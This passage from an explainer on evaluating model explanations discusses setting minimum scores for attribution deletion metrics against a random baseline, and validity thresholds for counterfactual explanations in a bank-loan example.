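Setting a minimum is difficult because few metrics have agreed thresholds. Baselines help to interpret a score, but even a method that clearly beats random may not be good enough to rely on. In the running example, the average deletion score over all six possible removal orders is 1.67, and the best possible score is 0.67. Attribution B, with 2.33 or 2.67, is therefore worse than random, while C, with 0.67 or 1.33, is better. In a large network, nobody can check every order, so the best possible score is usually unknown.

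Some thresholds follow from how the explanations will be used. The bank could require 100% validity, because an applicant who followed an invalid counterfactual would make a change that would not lead to approval, and the bank can check each counterfactual before sending the letter. The researcher has no similar basis for deciding how much infidelity is acceptable.
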